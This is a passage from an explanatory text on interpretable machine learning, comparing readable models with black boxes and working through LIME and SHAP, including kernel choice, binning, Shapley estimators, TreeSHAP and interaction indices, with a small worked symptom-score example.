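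Additive models fall behind black boxes more often in regression than in classification. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), XGBoost beat a plain additive model on 12 of 14 regression datasets but only 5 of 10 classification datasets. The paper's method lets a feature's curve change under stated conditions, for example one curve for weekdays and another for weekends. It closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification.

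The choice among readable models matters too. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, clearly led, and linear models were at the bottom. In classification, EBMs had only a slight lead, and most of the other methods had overlapping results. Somebody who tries only a linear model may therefore greatly overestimate the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model.

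### When a readable model is hard to get

Images and text are the hardest cases because their basic features have no plain meaning. A short rule list over pixels would be useless, since no single pixel represents a beak. Rudin and colleagues have built neural networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images. Such a network classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow partly because its head resembles a typical sparrow's head. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. The comparisons determine the output, but they don't show why the network treats two patches as similar.

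An organisation that buys a model usually can't replace it with a readable one of its own, and the seller has little reason to offer one. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if customers could do the calculation on paper. Rudin has proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least making companies report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

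Some models of a readable type are too long to read. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six levels of questions because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. An EBM with 100 curves and dozens of pair terms still gives an exact list of contributions for each patient, but few doctors would study the whole model.

Finding short models can also take a lot of computation. With 30 features, a score could be built from any of over a billion subsets, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that leading solvers for one common class of such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware. AI agents may also reduce the human effort. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), coding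 agents devised 467 new models, some of which were both more accurate and more readable than standard ones. However, the readability tests used AI agents as readers, so people may not find the new models any easier to read.

### What should decide the choice

When the features have plain meanings, it makes sense to start by training an EBM and a short score or rule list alongside the black box, with equal effort on each, and comparing them on held-out cases. Developers should then work out what any difference in accuracy means in practice. For a lender, using the black box to catch three more defaults in every 10,000 loans is probably worth less than being able to give every refused applicant the exact reasons. But a hospital's patients are better served by a neural network if it detects tumours that the best readable model misses.

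How the explanation will be used matters as much as the size of the gap. An engineer looking for faults can start from rough explanations and check each suspicion by experiment, but someone contesting a refusal needs to be certain that the stated reasons are the real ones. A readable model also helps when a person has to combine its output with other information. For example, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges may not know this, but they would see it in a published list of factors.

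The intended readers should try the model before anyone calls it readable. A lender can give loan officers ten applications and ask them to work out the model's decisions. If they can't, a shorter model may be worth a small loss of accuracy. If no readable model is good enough, the lender can keep the best one for comparison and have staff examine the cases where its decisions differ from the black box's.

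## Explaining one prediction with LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a black box's output for one case by fitting a small linear model, the surrogate, to the black box's outputs for altered versions of that case. The surrogate only has to approximate the black box near that case, where even a complicated model may be roughly linear.

### The procedure

In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, Google's Inception network received a photograph of an acoustic guitar and gave "electric guitar" as the most likely label, with a probability of 0.32. LIME explains such an output in seven steps:

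1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, each of which can be present or absent. For a photograph, these are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. For a document, they are words.
2. Create altered versions of the case by removing parts at random. LIME deletes words and paints patches grey.
3. Run the black box on every version and record the output, here the probability of "electric guitar".
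4. Give each version a weight, which is larger the closer the version is to the original.
5. Select the few parts that best account for the outputs (ten in this example).
6. Fit a linear surrogate that predicts the outputs from the presence or absence of those parts, with more attention to versions with larger weights.
7. Report the surrogate's coefficients as the parts' attributions.

For the guitar, LIME highlighted the fretboard, which makes the network's mistake understandable.

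The parts can differ from the features that the black box uses. A text classifier may turn each word into a long list of numbers, but the explanation can still refer to words. The choice of parts also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of patches can explain that label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

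### The objective

LIME chooses the surrogate *g* that minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*)

The sum runs over all the altered versions. For each version, *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts remain, and *z* is the same version in the form the black box accepts. The black box's output is *f*(*z*) and the surrogate's is *g*(*z*′), so the term in brackets is the surrogate's error.

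The weight *π*(*z*) comes from an exponential kernel:

*π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*² / *σ*²)

*D* is the distance between the version and the original case, and *σ* is the kernel width. An unaltered version has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.37 at a distance of *σ* and to 0.02 at twice that distance.

Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the surrogate uses at most *K* parts and to infinity otherwise, so *K* strictly limits the explanation's length. Finding the best *K* parts exactly would take too long, so they select parts with the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak features, and then fit the coefficients by least squares. The official lime package uses other shortcuts by default. If the user wants six parts or fewer, it adds them one at a time. Otherwise, it fits a model with all the parts and keeps those with the largest effects. In both cases, it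 then fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero.

### The sickness score by hand

Take the patient with both fever and cough, whose sickness score is 2. There are only four possible versions of this case, so we can use all of them instead of a random sample. The two symptoms play the same role in the model, so the surrogate gives them the same coefficient, *b*:

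surrogate score = *a* + *b* × number of symptoms

With equal weights, the coefficient for fever is the average score with fever minus the average score without it:

(2 + 5)/2 − (5 + 0)/2 = 3.5 − 2.5 = +1

The average score is 3 and the average number of symptoms is 1, so *a* = 3 − 1 = 2.

Now suppose that closer versions count more. The case itself gets a weight of 1, each version with one symptom gets 0.5, and the version with neither gets 0.1. In the best fit, the weighted errors add up to zero, and they still do after we multiply each one by its number of symptoms. This gives two equations:

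2.1*a* + 3*b* = 7

3*a* + 5*b* = 9

In the first equation, 2.1 is the sum of the weights, 3 is the weighted number of symptoms (1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1), and 7 is the weighted sum of the scores (1 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 0). The solution is *b* = −1.4 and *a* = 5.33, so the surrogate predicts 5.33 − 2.8 = 2.53 for the patient.

| Version | Model | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, closer versions count more |
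|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 2 | 4 | 2.53 |
| Fever only | 5 | 3 | 3.93 |
| Cough only | 5 | 3 | 3.93 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 5.33 |
| Coefficient of each symptom | | +1 | −1.4 |

The same model, patient and four versions therefore give two opposite explanations. The negative one is more useful to a doctor who wonders what would happen if one symptom went away, since the score would rise from 2 to 5. The positive one describes the average effect of a symptom across patients with and without the other. (SHAP also gives each symptom +1 if it starts from a healthy person.)

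Neither surrogate fits well, and the lime package provides two figures that would show this. One is the surrogate's prediction for the case, which is 4 or 2.53 here instead of 2. The other is R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, which is 0.11 with equal weights and 0.25 with the others.

### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. They trained a decision tree and a logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. Neither model could use more than ten words for any one review, so the researchers knew which words each prediction relied on. On average, LIME's ten-word explanations contained more than 90% of the words that the model used. A simpler method, which repeatedly deleted the most influential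 remaining word, did much worse on the decision tree because deleting a single word often left the tree's output unchanged.

This test only checks which features an explanation includes. Both explanations of the sickness score would pass it perfectly, although they differ on whether the symptoms raise or lower the score.

In the newsgroup experiment described earlier, the classifier with the better test accuracy did worse on new web pages. For each explanation method, 100 crowd workers compared the two classifiers on six documents, with at most six words highlighted in each. They chose the classifier that did better on the web pages more often when an algorithm had picked varied documents that covered the most important words than when the documents were random. Other workers then improved the classifier that had done worse by marking words for deletion. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average,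 and after three rounds the classifier did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

The 27 people in the husky and wolf study were graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They answered before and after seeing explanations, with no comparison group, so some who stopped trusting the bad classifier may have changed their minds simply because they looked at the photographs again.

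### How wide the kernel should be

The sickness score shows how much depends on the kernel width. Let *u* be the weight of a version with one symptom removed. If squared distance is the number of symptoms removed, the exponential kernel gives the version with neither symptom a weight of *u*², and each symptom's coefficient works out as

*b* = (5*u* − 3) / (1 + *u*)

The coefficient is positive when *u* is above 0.6 and negative when *u* is below 0.6. As the kernel narrows, the coefficient approaches −3, the true effect of adding the second symptom.

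The lime package sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and its kernel has 2*σ*² where the original formula has *σ*². For two features, *u* is about 0.64 and the coefficient is +0.13. With default settings, LIME would therefore report that each symptom slightly raised the patient's score, even though the score would rise by 3 if either symptom disappeared.

This default is wide for any number of features. With tabular data, a version that differs from the case in every feature still gets 41% of the full weight. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, argue that such a kernel can't be considered truly local.

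A very narrow kernel causes a different problem because it gives almost all the weight to versions that are nearly identical to the case. The surrogate then has little to compare the case with, and the ridge penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. Between very narrow and very wide kernels, a coefficient can change sign. In one document examined in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), the word "came" had a negative influence at a width of about 0.1 and a positive influence above 0.2. The default width for text is 25. Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg, who have analysed LIME mathematically, recommend wide kernels to avoid this unstable range. Wide kernels make explanations more repeatable but less local, so a user who wants to know about one patient may do better to try several widths and distrust any coefficient whose sign changes.

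### What LIME computes for a table

LIME can't remove a numeric feature such as a patient's age, so by default it divides each numeric feature's values into four bins with equal numbers of training cases. To create an altered version of the original case, LIME picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of the bin. A feature counts as present if its new value falls in the same bin as the original value, and absent otherwise. The resulting explanation might be, for example, that "age between 30 and 45" raised the predicted risk.

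In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients from this procedure settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows. For a very wide kernel, the coefficient of feature *j* approaches

*β*ⱼ = *p*/(*p* − 1) × (E[*f*(*x*) | *x*ⱼ in the case's bin] − E[*f*(*x*)])

where *p* is the number of bins and E means the average over the altered versions. This is the same as the black box's average output when the feature is in the case's bin, minus its average output when the feature is in any other bin. The +1 in the sickness example is this difference, with "present" and "absent" in place of the bins.

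LIME gives a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any feature the black box does not use. If the black box is linear, each coefficient is proportional to the feature's weight in the black box. The explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so a small change to a model changes its explanation only slightly.

Binning also has drawbacks. Two applicants whose values all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, even if the model treats them differently. If one applicant's income rises by a pound and crosses into the next bin, her explanation may change abruptly.

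The number of bins can also make LIME give a coefficient of zero to a feature that the model uses. Suppose a linear model multiplies a feature by 3, the feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the case has a value of 1. With four bins, the case is in the bin from 0 to 5, whose average is 2.5. The other three bins average −0.83, a difference of 3.33, so the coefficient is 3 × 3.33 = 10. With five bins, the case is in the middle bin, from −2 to 2. Its average and the average of the others are both 0, so the coefficient is 0. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this effect in an experiment with ten features, where changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

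Comparing coefficients between features is risky for the same reason. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, applied a simplified version of LIME to a model that adds 10 times one feature and subtracts 10 times another. The two features matter equally, but their coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. When the researchers reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. The later paper shows that changing the width can't make a linear model's features disappear in default LIME, but it can still reverse the signs of coefficients for non-linear models.

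### How many samples

Two runs of LIME on the same case usually give different explanations, because each run draws its own random versions of the case. Drawing more versions reduces the difference, but a case with many parts or a narrow kernel may need an impractical number. By default, the lime package draws 5,000 versions for a table row and 1,000 for an image.

Other tools that offer LIME use far fewer samples than the lime package. The default is 150 in a library from deel-ai and 100 in a text library from for-sight-ai. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 samples and a kernel width of 0.1, while the lime package's default width for tables is never below 0.75. A finding that "LIME is unstable" may therefore apply only to the settings tested. Rerunning LIME several times with new random samples is an easy way to see how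 much an explanation varies.

### How to divide an image

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of dividing scanned pages into parts. They trained a neural network to sort pages into 16 types and explained its outputs for invoices, budgets and forms. Two standard methods for photographs, Quickshift and SLIC, group similar pixels, which breaks lines of text into irregular fragments. They compared these methods with boxes around each piece of text and with a plain grid. For each method, they measured how well the surrogate fitted and how closely repeated runs agreed on the ranking of the parts, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

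| Parts | Agreement between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |

Explanations with fewer parts generally became stable with fewer samples, which helps explain the grid's high agreement. But a large square can contain both an important phrase and empty paper, so the most repeatable explanation isn't necessarily the most informative.

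The choice of parts also affected whether LIME exposed a fault. Many pages in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their type, and classifiers learn to rely on them. In a sample of 60 pages, the text-box explanations ranked the code as the most important part on 15 pages. The SLIC explanations placed it in the top five on only five of those pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. An auditor who saw only the SLIC explanations would probably have missed the reliance on codes.

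### Samples that could not exist

LIME varies each feature of a table separately, even when the features are closely related. A sample may therefore describe a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The black box's training data included no such person, so its output may be arbitrary, but that output still affects the surrogate. Deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image causes the same problem. Turning off the bins doesn't by itself make the samples more local, because the lime package then draws values around the average of the training data unless the user sets it to draw them around the case.

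LIME could still mislead if its samples were realistic. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) argue in *Regional Explanations* that it can give importance to irrelevant features even when all features are independent and the calculation is exact. For example, a lender's model might use one formula for homeowners and another for tenants, with rent only in the tenants' formula. When LIME explains why a homeowner was refused, it also samples tenants, so rent can get a coefficient although it played no part in the decision. Amoukou and Brunel propose dividing cases into groups in which the same features matter and reporting each feature's importance within each group. Their method measures how much worse predictions become without a feature, which requires known outcomes and retraining the model for each feature left out.

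### What the variants gain and cost

Many variants of LIME change how it draws samples. GLIME draws more of them near the case being explained, instead of drawing them widely and then giving most of them little weight. This makes results more stable for the same number of queries. DLIME replaces random samples with similar real cases from the training data, so it gives the same answer every time, but it needs access to that data. An explanation can be repeatable without being right. The sickness calculation involved no randomness, but its sign still depended on the weights.

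Other variants replace the linear surrogate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a type of decision tree. Shrestha and colleagues use a model made of straight segments joined at chosen points, and draw their samples from a ball around the case. They tested this method, HF-LIME, on five datasets with three kinds of black box and six kernel widths. Its surrogate's average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that samples the same way but keeps a linear surrogate, reduced the error by 47%, so most of the gain seems to come from better samples. The comparison favours HF-LIME and LEMON over LIME, because the researchers measured error on points from the same kind of ball that these two methods use for training.

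A surrogate that fits better may be harder to turn into attributions. The sickness score has a perfect surrogate, which adds 5 for each symptom and subtracts 8 when both are present, but someone still has to decide how to divide the −8 between fever and cough. HF-LIME adds up the coefficients of all the segments that involve a feature, so a segment that only affects people over 60 can contribute to the age attribution of a 30-year-old.

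*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the boundary between two decisions. The method starts from points near the case and changes each one slightly until the black box's decision flips, then changes it back until the decision flips again. It fits a linear surrogate to the resulting pairs of points, which lie just on either side of the boundary. Across 18 combinations of dataset and neural network, ABLE had the most faithful surrogate in 16. It was the most stable in 12 and tied for most stable in four more. Each starting point requires two searches for the boundary, so the method is expensive if every query costs money. It also explains something slightly different from LIME. A refused applicant learns which features separate approval from refusal at the nearest part of the boundary, which is useful if she plans to reapply. If her case is far from the boundary, though,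 those features may have little effect on her current score.

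## Explaining one prediction with SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) compares a model's prediction for a case with its output when nothing is known about the case, and divides the difference among the features. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for sharing the proceeds of joint work.

### Shapley's problem

Suppose a workshop has an owner and two workers. Nobody can earn anything without the owner's machines, and each worker who uses them brings in £100, so the three earn £200 together. If each person were paid what the workshop would lose without them, the owner would get £200 and each worker £100, for a total of £400, twice the money available.

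Shapley's solution is to imagine the people arriving one at a time. We credit each person with the increase in earnings when they arrive, then average these credits over every possible order of arrival. A worker adds £100 if the owner is already there and nothing otherwise. Each worker arrives after the owner in half the orders, so each worker gets £50 and the owner gets the remaining £100.

For *n* players, the share of player *i* is

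*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × (*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*))

The sum runs over every group *S* without player *i*, |*S*| is the number of players in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is what the group earns by itself. The fraction in square brackets is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

In SHAP, the players are the features, and the value function *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. A feature's attribution is the average change in the output when that feature becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known. Computing *v*(*S*) requires a rule for handling the unknown features. For the sickness score, we can treat an unknown symptom as absent.

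### The sickness score in two orders

A patient with both fever and cough has a score of 2. Two features can become known in only two orders:

| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | +5 | −3 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | +5 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

The score starts at 0, and the two attributions of +1 bring it to 2. However, removing just one symptom would raise the score to 5. A doctor might take "+1 for cough" to mean that curing the cough would lower the score by 1, when it would actually raise the score by 3.

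The attributions don't depend on the score of 5 for a single symptom. If a single symptom gave a score of 50, each symptom would add 50 when it came first and −48 when it came second, which still averages +1. If a single symptom gave 0, the average would again be +1. All three models give the same attributions, so the doctor can't tell from them whether curing the cough would raise the score, as in the first two models, or lower it, as in the third.

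### Three properties and a theorem

An additive attribution consists of a starting value and one number for each feature. Lundberg and Lee list three properties that such an attribution should have:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the attributions add up to the model's output for the case. The two LIME surrogates for the sickness score lack this property, since they predicted 4 and 2.53 instead of 2.
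- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets an attribution of zero. For a patient with only a fever, fever gets +5 and cough gets 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution doesn't fall. Suppose the score for both symptoms rises from 2 to 4. A cough still adds 5 by itself, but it now subtracts 1 instead of 3 from the score of someone with a fever, and its attribution rises from 1 to 2.

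According to their theorem, only Shapley values have all three properties. The theorem builds on a 1985 proof by Peyton Young, which also assumed symmetry, meaning that two features that contribute equally must get equal attributions. Lundberg and Lee included symmetry among their assumptions in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), but called it redundant a year later. The sickness score shows that it is needed, because a rule that always adds fever first would give fever +5 and cough −3 and still have all three properties. Few people would object to symmetry, so this hardly weakens the case for SHAP.

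A more serious limitation is that the theorem only compares additive attributions. It doesn't establish whether one number per feature is a good summary of a model in which one symptom reverses the effect of another. It also takes the value function as given, so two analysts who treat unknown features differently can both satisfy the theorem and report different attributions for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the choice of value function as often the most consequential one in methods based on Shapley values.

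### Asking people to share the credit

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP agrees with human judgement, using workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one study, 30 people divided the sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. In the other, 52 people divided the winnings of three men, who together received $1 for each question their top scorer answered correctly. The first man got five right, the second four and the third none, so they won $5. SHAP gives the first man $3, the second $2 and the third nothing, because the first two share credit equally for four of the dollars and the first gets sole credit for the fifth. Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods tested.

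This is evidence that SHAP divides credit roughly as people do, which may make its explanations easier to accept, but it isn't evidence that they are faithful to the model. The studies assumed that a good explanation should match one from a person who understands the model. However, someone who fully understood the sickness score could also have said that each symptom lowers this patient's score by 3. And anyone who halved the patient's score of 2, without looking at the rest of the model, would have matched SHAP exactly.

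### KernelSHAP

With *n* features there are 2ⁿ combinations of known and unknown features, so each extra feature doubles the work. If evaluating one combination takes a millisecond, an exact calculation takes about 17 minutes for 20 features, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40. In practice, evaluating one combination may require many runs of the model, because SHAP often averages over many reference cases to fill in the unknown features.

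KernelSHAP avoids most of this work by using regression. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's weighted regression yields Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and weights each version of the case by

*π*(*z*′) = (*n* − 1) / (C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*))

where *k* is the number of known features in the version and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *n*. The weight is infinite when *k* is 0 or *n*. This forces the surrogate to match the model exactly when no features are known and when all of them are.

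For the sickness score, these two exact matches mean that the starting value is 0 and the attributions add up to 2. If fever gets *φ*, cough gets 2 − *φ*. The two versions with one symptom each have a weight of 1 / (2 × 1 × 1) = ½, so the regression minimises

½(5 − *φ*)² + ½(5 − (2 − *φ*))²

The minimum is at *φ* = 1, as before. The surrogate therefore predicts a score of 1 for a patient with one symptom, although the model gives 5. SHAP's surrogate always matches the model at the starting point and at the case being explained, but it can be far off for inputs in between.

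SHAP's kernel isn't local in LIME's sense. With four features, a version with one known feature gets the same weight (0.25) as a version with three, and a version with two gets half that weight. The choice of kernel can reverse the direction of estimated effects, as LIME's kernel did when Lundberg and Lee explained a ten-feature decision tree in 2016.

With many features, KernelSHAP evaluates a random sample of the combinations and fits the regression to those. Implementations usually draw the combinations in opposite pairs, so that every feature known in one is unknown in the other. Researchers had long observed that pairing made the estimates more accurate, but they didn't fully know why. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that Shapley values depend only on the differences between opposite combinations. In the sickness score, "fever only"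 and "cough only" are opposites with equal scores, so their difference is zero whether both are 5 or 50. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that KernelSHAP with pairing gives exactly the same estimates as a larger regression with an extra term for every pair of features, so users get the benefit of those terms without fitting them.

### Better estimates from fewer evaluations

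The simplest estimator draws random orders of the features and averages each feature's contribution over those orders. Halving its error takes about four times as many evaluations. Each evaluation also helps estimate at most two attributions, while KernelSHAP uses every evaluation to estimate all of them.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, improved KernelSHAP by changing which combinations it samples. Their method, Leverage SHAP, first picks the number of known features, with every number from 1 to *n* − 1 equally likely, then picks a random combination of that size. Its error was about 50% lower than that of the KernelSHAP version in the widely used shap package. They also proved that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to *n* log *n* is enough to get close to the best possible regression fit. *First-Order Efficiency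 for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that, for a related standard of accuracy, on the order of *n* log² *n* evaluations are enough for Leverage SHAP and *n* log⁴ *n* for KernelSHAP. These results show how the sufficient number of evaluations grows with *n*, but they leave out constant factors, so a user can't work out from them exactly how many to run.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) replaces the linear surrogate with a tree-based model. Its Tree MSR method fits this model to the sampled evaluations, calculates the model's Shapley values exactly, and then uses further evaluations to correct for its differences from the original model. The table shows average errors over eight datasets, with 40 evaluations per feature. The last column is the square root of the one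 before it, which gives the typical error as a share of the attributions' overall size.

| Estimator | Relative squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders (Permutation SHAP) | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

Tree MSR's squared error is 11 times lower than that of random orders, but its typical error is only about three times lower. It needs enough evaluations to fit its trees, and with very few it does worse than KernelSHAP. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calculated exact SHAP values for larger neural networks than had been feasible before. On these networks, Tree MSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets, but Leverage SHAP still beat KernelSHAP.

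The proof about opposite combinations led to another estimator, OddSHAP, which models only the interactions that can affect Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators on eight tasks, with about 100 evaluations per feature, and OddSHAP had the best average rank. With 10,000 evaluations, its squared error was at least 6 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, and 62 times lower on a cancer dataset. However, its running time grows with the cube of the number of evaluations.

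These methods decide in advance how to sample. ShaplEIG instead uses the results so far to choose the most informative combination to try next, but its own calculations can take hours or days. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cuts this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. Given the same total time, it was on average more accurate than the best non-adaptive estimators when a single evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. That makes it attractive for large neural networks, but for a small tabular model that runs in under a millisecond, it is simpler to use an older estimator with more evaluations.

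### TreeSHAP

SHAP can avoid sampling for decision trees and models built from them. TreeSHAP follows the branches of each tree. When a split depends on a known feature, it takes the branch that matches the case being explained. When the feature is unknown, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. It organises these calculations efficiently, so the running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the trees' depth, instead of doubling with every feature.

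Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, note that this version is the most widely used in practice but can give different explanations for equivalent trees. The sickness score shows how. Suppose that among 100 training patients, 40 had neither symptom, 10 had only a fever, 10 had only a cough and 40 had both. The average score is 1.8, so the attributions for a patient with both symptoms must add up to 0.2. We can write the model as a tree that asks about fever first or as one that asks about cough first. The two trees always give the same scores, but TreeSHAP explains them differently:

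| First question in the tree | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | −0.35 | +0.55 |
| Cough | +0.55 | −0.35 |

In the first tree, if only the fever is known, TreeSHAP uses the fact that 80% of patients with a fever also have a cough. If only the cough is known, it ignores the connection between the symptoms and uses the overall fever rate of 50%. In the second tree, it uses the connection when only the cough is known and ignores it when only the fever is known. So an applicant's explanation could depend on an arbitrary detail of how the training algorithm arranged the tree.

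Another version of TreeSHAP fills in unknown features from a separate set of reference cases, which avoids this problem but can be slow. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) estimates that the shap package would need several days to explain a large test set against a large reference set, even with shallow trees. Its algorithm was 33 times faster than the previous best for trees 12 levels deep and 162 times faster at 15 levels.

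The more common version has also become faster. Wettenstein and colleagues rewrote its calculation as an integral that they can compute accurately from only eight points, however deep the tree is. On 12 benchmark models, their method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times faster than TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. The developers of the boosted-tree library XGBoost have merged it into their code.

### Learned estimators and the limits of exact calculation

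A company that has to explain millions of decisions can train a second neural network to output the attributions directly. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes one that is trained across a whole dataset and can then explain each case in a single run. Its attributions always add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting value, but individual attributions can still be wrong, and the network may do badly on an unusual applicant. The company should therefore check a sample of its outputs against a slower estimator.

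Theory suggests that approximations will remain necessary. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that exact calculation can be fast for XGBoost trees but is hard for neural networks, even when SHAP simply replaces unknown features with fixed values. For some kinds of model, exact calculation is fast with simple value functions like this but NP-hard with one that accounts for relationships between features. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) finds that limiting a neural network's number of layers doesn't make the problem easy, but that limiting both the width and the number of connections does for binarised networks, a heavily simplified type. Musco and Witter note that even approximation is NP-hard if the estimates must be guaranteed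 to fall within a fixed percentage of the true values.

### How to read a SHAP chart

A common SHAP chart, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2016, shows one prediction as a row of coloured bars. It starts at the base value, which is the output when no features are known, and ends at the model's prediction. Red bars move the output to the right and blue bars move it to the left, each by the size of its attribution. For the patient with both symptoms, the chart starts at 0 and two red bars, each of length 1, bring the output to 2.

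Turning many of these charts on their side and placing them next to each other shows patterns across a dataset. Lundberg and Lee did this for a model that predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Marital status was the most powerful predictor, so they suspected that many people had reported a couple's joint income instead of their own. This is a good use of the chart because someone could then check that suspicion.

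As the sickness score showed, a bar doesn't measure the effect of removing or changing a feature. Changing the feature and running the model again shows how the prediction would change, but not how the real outcome would. A long bar for marital status doesn't mean that getting married would raise someone's income.

A feature can have a bar of length zero even if the model used it. Suppose the sickness score were 0 instead of 2 for a patient with both symptoms. Each symptom would then add 5 if it came first and subtract 5 if it came second, so both attributions would be zero. But removing either symptom would raise the score to 5.

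Readers should also check the scale, because many charts for yes-or-no predictions use log-odds, as the additive pneumonia model described earlier does. On that scale, the same bar can mean different changes in risk for different patients. A bar of +0.8 raises a probability of 10% to about 20%, but a probability of 50% to 69%.

### Reporting interactions

Since a single number per feature can't show how features combine, several extensions of SHAP add numbers for pairs or larger groups. The basic measure for a pair compares the effect of knowing both features with the sum of their separate effects:

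*v*(*S* with both) − *v*(*S* with the first) − *v*(*S* with the second) + *v*(*S*)

The Shapley interaction index, whose formula *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) sets out, is a weighted average of this quantity over all groups *S* of the other features. The sickness score has no other features, so the index is simply

2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8

SHAP interaction values, one of these extensions, split the −8 equally between the two symptoms, and the rest of each symptom's attribution is its main effect. Each symptom's ordinary attribution of +1 is therefore the sum of a main effect of +5 and an interaction share of −4. The numbers +5, +5 and −8 appear in the exact formula for the sickness score given earlier, so a doctor can use them to work out that curing the cough would remove both its +5 and the −8, raising the score by 3.

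Other extensions include the Shapley–Taylor index, Faith-Shap and *n*-Shapley values. They differ in how they distribute the effects of larger groups of features when the explanation stops at pairs or triples. According to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), Bordt and von Luxburg showed that such an index recovers a generalised additive model exactly if it covers groups as large as the model's terms. An explanation that stops at pairs is therefore complete for an explainable boosting machine with pair terms, but not necessarily for a neural network.

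Interactions are becoming faster to calculate. For pairs, the method now in XGBoost was between 3.8 and 58 times faster than the older one on an ordinary processor. Reducing the reader's work is harder, because a model with 30 features has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Showing only the largest interactions keeps the explanation short, but the numbers no longer add up to the prediction unless the chart includes the rest as a single total.

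The meaning of an interaction can also be unclear. A negative interaction is often read as redundancy, where two features carry the same information, and *How do features act in an individual prediction?* points out that it can also arise when one feature switches off the effect of another. Suppose one model gives a score of 5 to anyone with a fever, a cough or both, and another gives 5 to anyone with a fever but no cough. Both give everyone else 0. The interaction is −5 in both models, but curing the cough of a patient with both symptoms changes nothing in the first and raises the score from 0 to 5 in the second. The main effect of a cough is +5 in the first model and 0 in the second, so a chart that lists interactions should show the main effects next to them.

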